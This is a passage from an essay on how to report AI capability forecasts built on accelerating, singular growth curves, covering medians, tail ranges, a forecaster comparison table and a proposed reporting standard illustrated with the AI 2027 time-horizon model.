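| None | 10 | Infinite | 5% |

Changing the ceiling changes the mean but not the median or the chance of exceeding 100, and the ceiling is usually what the forecaster knows least about. Without a ceiling, the mean is infinite even if the singular curve gets only 1% of the weight and an ordinary exponential gets 99%.

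The median size is finite only before year 20, because from then on at least half the simulations are past t*. By year 12, t* has already passed in a tenth of the simulations, and the formula gives negative sizes for them. The forecaster has to count these simulations as above every level or, better, stop using the curve before year 12.

It is often easier to ask when the quantity will pass a stated level. On this curve, with C still 100, it passes 100 one year before t*. The median date is therefore year 19, with an 80% chance that it passes between years 11 and 27. These numbers stay the same with any ceiling above 100. An average date would be less safe to report, because any chance that the quantity never reaches the level makes the average infinite.

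The August 2026 forecasts for fully automated coding follow this practice. They assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are about two years apart, but the values in the last column differ by four decades, so a reader who saw only the medians would miss most of the disagreement.

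### A short reporting standard

Medians and ranges still don't tell a reader whether a singular curve is responsible for the result. A forecast that includes one should also state:

1. the assumption that produces the infinity
2. the range of the data, and the level beyond which the forecaster doesn't use the curve
3. the result with the singular curve and the result without it
4. the weight the singular curve gets, and why
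5. an observation that would show that the trend has broken.

The third item matters most because the AI 2027 model's single median mixed two very different forecasts, and a reader who rejected shrinking doubling times could not easily remove their effect. The fifth item needs a number and a deadline, because supporters of the forecast can explain away almost any slowdown after it has happened.

The AI Futures Project could have reported its time-horizon method in April 2025 roughly as follows. This simplified version leaves out the speed-up from AI research and uses Jurkovic's threshold. The dates and probabilities follow from the model's central settings and its 80% range for the first doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months, but the test at the end is new.

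> AI systems can now complete software tasks that take people 15 minutes, with 80% reliability. There is a little over a one-in-three chance that the task length they can handle at that reliability will pass one and a half working months by the end of 2027. If the doubling time stays constant, the chance is about a quarter, and the central date is January 2029 (80% range: May 2027 to October 2032). If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the chance is a little over half, and the central date is September 2027 (80% range: August 2026 to early 2030). This faster curve becomes infinite in January 2029 because it assumes that doublings keep getting easier at every length, which is no reason to expect a particular event on that date. Few of the tasks behind the trend take more than eight hours, and this forecast does not use the curve beyond one and a half months. The faster curve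 gets 45% of the weight, the steady one 45% and slower growth 10%. The data fit more than one curve, so these weights rest on a judgment that long tasks share a few general skills. Going from 8 hours to 64 should take about 7 months on the faster curve and 13.5 on the steady one. If it takes more than 10 months, the faster curve should lose most of its weight.

The paragraph is longer than a headline, but it lets a reader disagree with a specific part. Someone who gives the faster curve a 10% probability instead of 45% can work out that the overall chance falls to somewhat over a quarter. The test also depends on the horizon rather than the date, so it stays fair if the horizon is slow to reach eight hours.

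### Two opposite errors

Some people report a forecast's date as if it were an event. In this example, they would announce that something will happen in January 2029, when that date is only where a formula stops giving answers. People also do this with forecasts that have no singularity. Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as a prediction that AI would surpass people in 2027. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can be years apart when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, as Lifland's does. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timing had been close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. The title was therefore already harder to read as a forecast by the time the story appeared.

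The opposite error is to dismiss the acceleration because the curve ends at infinity. World population could never have become infinite, yet for about thirty years the 1960 formula's only error was to predict too few people. Recent AI forecasts have also mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that the general public, AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) had all expected too little. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most of these forecasts didn't use a singular curve, so the result doesn't favor one, but it does show that caution about extreme curves can become a habit of forecasting too low.

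In 2025, a software company might have wanted to know whether AI would be able to do week-long programming tasks within two years. An infinite horizon in 2029 was impossible, but that was irrelevant to the company's question. By November 2026, the best systems were succeeding at about half of such tasks in METR's tests.
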